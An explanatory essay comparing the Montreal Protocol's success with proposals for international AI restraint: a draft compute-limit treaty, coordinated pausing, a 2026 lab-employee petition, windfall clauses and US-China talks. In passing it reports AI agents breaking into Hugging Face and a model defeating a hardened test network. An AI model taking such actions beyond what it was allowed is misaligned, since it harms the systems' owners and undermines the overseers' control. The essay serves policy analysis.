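Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, did not burn and were barely poisonous. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and used them to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to stop using them altogether, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

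The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that acting alone would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Many other countries had less to gain or could not afford to switch, so the agreement had to make cuts worthwhile for them.

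The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join partly by restricting trade. It banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to them. The restrictions also covered goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country would save 10 by staying out, but would lose 30 if it could not trade in these goods with anyone. While members account for a tenth of that trade, the country loses only 3 by staying out. Once they account for more than a third, it loses more than 10 and does better to join. The economist Scott Barrett credits these trade limits with much of the protocol's success, because each new member gave the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join.

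The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. From 1990, a fund also paid their added cost of switching to substitutes. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more as further countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Substitutes made the move away from CFCs tolerable for industry. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs. It had resisted regulation for years, but it was well placed to sell the replacements, which were harder for competitors to copy.

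Cheating also left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

| What made compliance pay | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
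| Limits on trade with outsiders | Covered the chemicals and products containing them | Possible for chips, but not for models that anyone can download |
| Money for reluctant states | Paid poorer countries to switch | Less useful, because the most important holdouts are rich |
| Substitutes | Did nearly the same job | None for a model more capable than today's |
| Harm to the user's own country | Large and widely accepted | Possibly far larger, but disputed |
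| Evidence of cheating | Air samples | No equivalent |

The trade limits are the easiest part to copy, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agreement whose members would deny high-end chips to outsiders and give one another technical help. That could put pressure on most countries, but much less on China, which can make its own chips.

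The lack of substitutes is a more serious problem. Refrigerators with a new coolant still kept food cold, so customers hardly noticed the change, but a company that gives up a more capable model gives up the product it hoped to sell. Existing models and specialised ones, such as software for driving cars, could replace part of the lost value, but not the advantage over rivals that developers and governments also want.

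### A treaty to halt advanced training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join.

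The treaty would ban developers from using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, used about four times the upper limit in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk only above 10^25 operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that such proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do.

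To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and track new ones using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, spies and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, 16 of these chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit and a week to reach the lower one.

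Better algorithms would gradually undermine these rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, too few to be monitored. The treaty therefore bans research that would reduce the computing needed to train advanced AI. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Their job would be easier because few people have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. This is still the weakest part of the scheme, because researchers don't need a data centre until they try a new idea at scale.

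The treaty works mainly by lowering each side's estimate of the chance that its rival will go ahead anyway. In Tan's example of a government that rates the catastrophe at 1,000, inspectors who would stop nine out of ten secret projects in time raise the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 237.5. Imperfect inspection can therefore reassure a government that takes the danger this seriously. A government that rates the catastrophe at 100 has a threshold of at most 37.5, however good the inspectors are, so it may still find cheating worthwhile.

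The coalition would first use diplomacy, sanctions and export controls against members that cheat and countries that stay out. It could then disrupt their AI projects, which would bring back the dangers of sabotage. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because a partial halt would cause only a short delay. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

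Leading AI companies and their investors would have strong reasons to refuse the treaty, and so would a government that believed it was winning. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up America's lead, some useful technology and some secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist. They also want the halt to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because otherwise inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened test network suggests that it may already be too late to halt before AI becomes dangerous at hacking, though not necessarily before it reaches superintelligence.

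### Pauses that depend on other companies

Companies could make smaller bargains among themselves. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Such a promise would let the leader spend longer on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

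The promise's weakness is that OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help, so an outsider could not prove that OpenAI had broken the promise. Several of the leading companies were also founded partly because their founders distrusted other developers' values, so few of them are likely to judge a rival worthy of help.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, replaces that judgement with tests. If a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause similar work until they have suitable precautions. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they find such abilities. Coordinated pausing reduces *L*, the loss from waiting, because competitors can't use one company's pause to pull ahead. But it also gives companies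 a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, since finding them would mean stopping work. A shared outside auditor would make it harder for companies to avoid looking.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies. Mowshowitz quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In a saved copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous.

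The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, so the tools for slowing together have to exist in advance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June and that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording.

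Competition law is another reason to involve the government, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to withhold products. One OpenAI signatory named antitrust among the obstacles. But the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition too soft. He objected that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the delay was meant to allow time for, would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and helped attract so many signatures. Both are probably right, but the vagueness has a drawback, because people who agree that there should be a way to slow or stop AI development may disagree completely about when to use it.

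The petition binds nobody, so it has no means of catching cheats. A binding agreement would have to cover work inside companies, where outsiders see little, as well as public releases. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing from the list of signatories' employers. Chinese developers would also have to join, or American companies would still have the same excuse to continue.

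Support for a pause did not stop the signatories' employers from releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five weeks after the petition. Pachocki wrote around that time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The petition's main point was that companies can't hold back alone, so releasing models wasn't quite hypocritical. But the signatures are better evidence of what employees want from a future agreement than of what their companies will do without one.

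### Sharing the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity. The promise has a low expected cost if companies make it early, while such profits look unlikely and nobody knows which company would earn them.

Their illustrative scale works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of annual profit. The dollar figures below assume that the world economy produces $120 trillion a year.

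| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | The first $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | More than $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with $3 trillion in annual profit would owe about $371 billion, or 12%. Alphabet's 2025 profit of roughly $130 billion would barely have reached the first band that requires payment.

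The clause is meant to make losing the race less frightening. In Tan's example where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, that requires giving the follower a 40% share. Under the windfall scale, a company would give away 40% of its profit only if it earned about $38 trillion a year, nearly a third of world output. Most of that money would go to people who were never in the race. A rival developer or the Chinese government might get little of it and would still lose its standing and security. The clause looks sensible for spreading the benefits of AI, but it is a weak way to slow a race.

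Auditors could check payments against a company's accounts, which is easier than searching for hidden chips. Companies would cheat mostly by moving profits to other firms or spending them. Even without meaning to cheat, an AI company can spend more than it earns, as Anthropic did when it made an operating loss on nearly $17 billion of quarterly revenue. A company that put every dollar into more data centres would owe nothing while it grew more powerful. If it became powerful enough to dominate the world economy, courts might not be able to make it pay.

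Shareholders would have reason to refuse, and more reason as large profits came closer. OpenAI's history is a warning that a promise to share profits can become harder to keep as a company needs more capital. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit in 2025, when it needed far more capital. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the company, so the public purpose did not disappear.

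### Whether AI is too useful and too common to control

Critics of nuclear-style controls say that all these schemes underestimate how widely people use AI. Few people felt a loss when their governments didn't build nuclear weapons, but AI helps people write, program and study medicine, and limiting it would affect ordinary businesses. Investors are exposed too. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

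The other difficulty is that AI models can be copied. Every state that wants a bomb has to obtain its own enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years and large plants. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. These open-weight models are also getting closer to the best commercial ones in capability.

This is a convincing case against controlling AI in general, but a less convincing one against limiting the largest training runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips and which only a few companies can afford. The MIRI treaty would leave current models in use for that reason. But because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, limits on training can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and the delay is valuable only if people use it to learn how to make such systems safe.

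### Where governments stood in December 2026

By November, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had not agreed to slow its development. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

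President Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews's headline that day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

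A channel for reporting incidents could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods might help both governments recognise a dangerous model. But neither measure lets one country check whether the other is training something it shouldn't, so they give little reason to expect restraint from a rival.

In September, US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It had not become law by early December. The power to block models would restrain American developers even if they did not trust one another, but it would not restrain foreign ones. Congress would be reluctant to use it for long if China kept developing its own models.

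### A taboo on one narrow act

The nuclear taboo covers detonating a weapon in war, not nuclear technology as a whole. A taboo on AI in general is hard to imagine when so many people rely on it, but a taboo on building superintelligence might be easier to imagine. More than 50,000 people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right among the signatories.

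Gene editing offers an encouraging precedent for restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Researchers continued to edit genes in patients and in the laboratory, so the condemnation applied to one use of a valuable technology. But that use was easy to identify, and He Jiankui had little to gain from it except fame.

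Superintelligence lacks the clear line that Schelling saw in nuclear use, because it would be much harder to recognise. The term has also become less clear, because Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", which the White House now uses for the technology in general. If the term also covers ordinary chatbots, it is harder to persuade the public to be horrified by superintelligence.

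Some narrower acts are easier to define. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule could well become a taboo, partly because nobody would make money by breaking it. A rule against letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision would do more to prevent a loss of control. But developers would have to give up far more to follow it, since several of them are racing to automate research, and they are doing so one task at a time.
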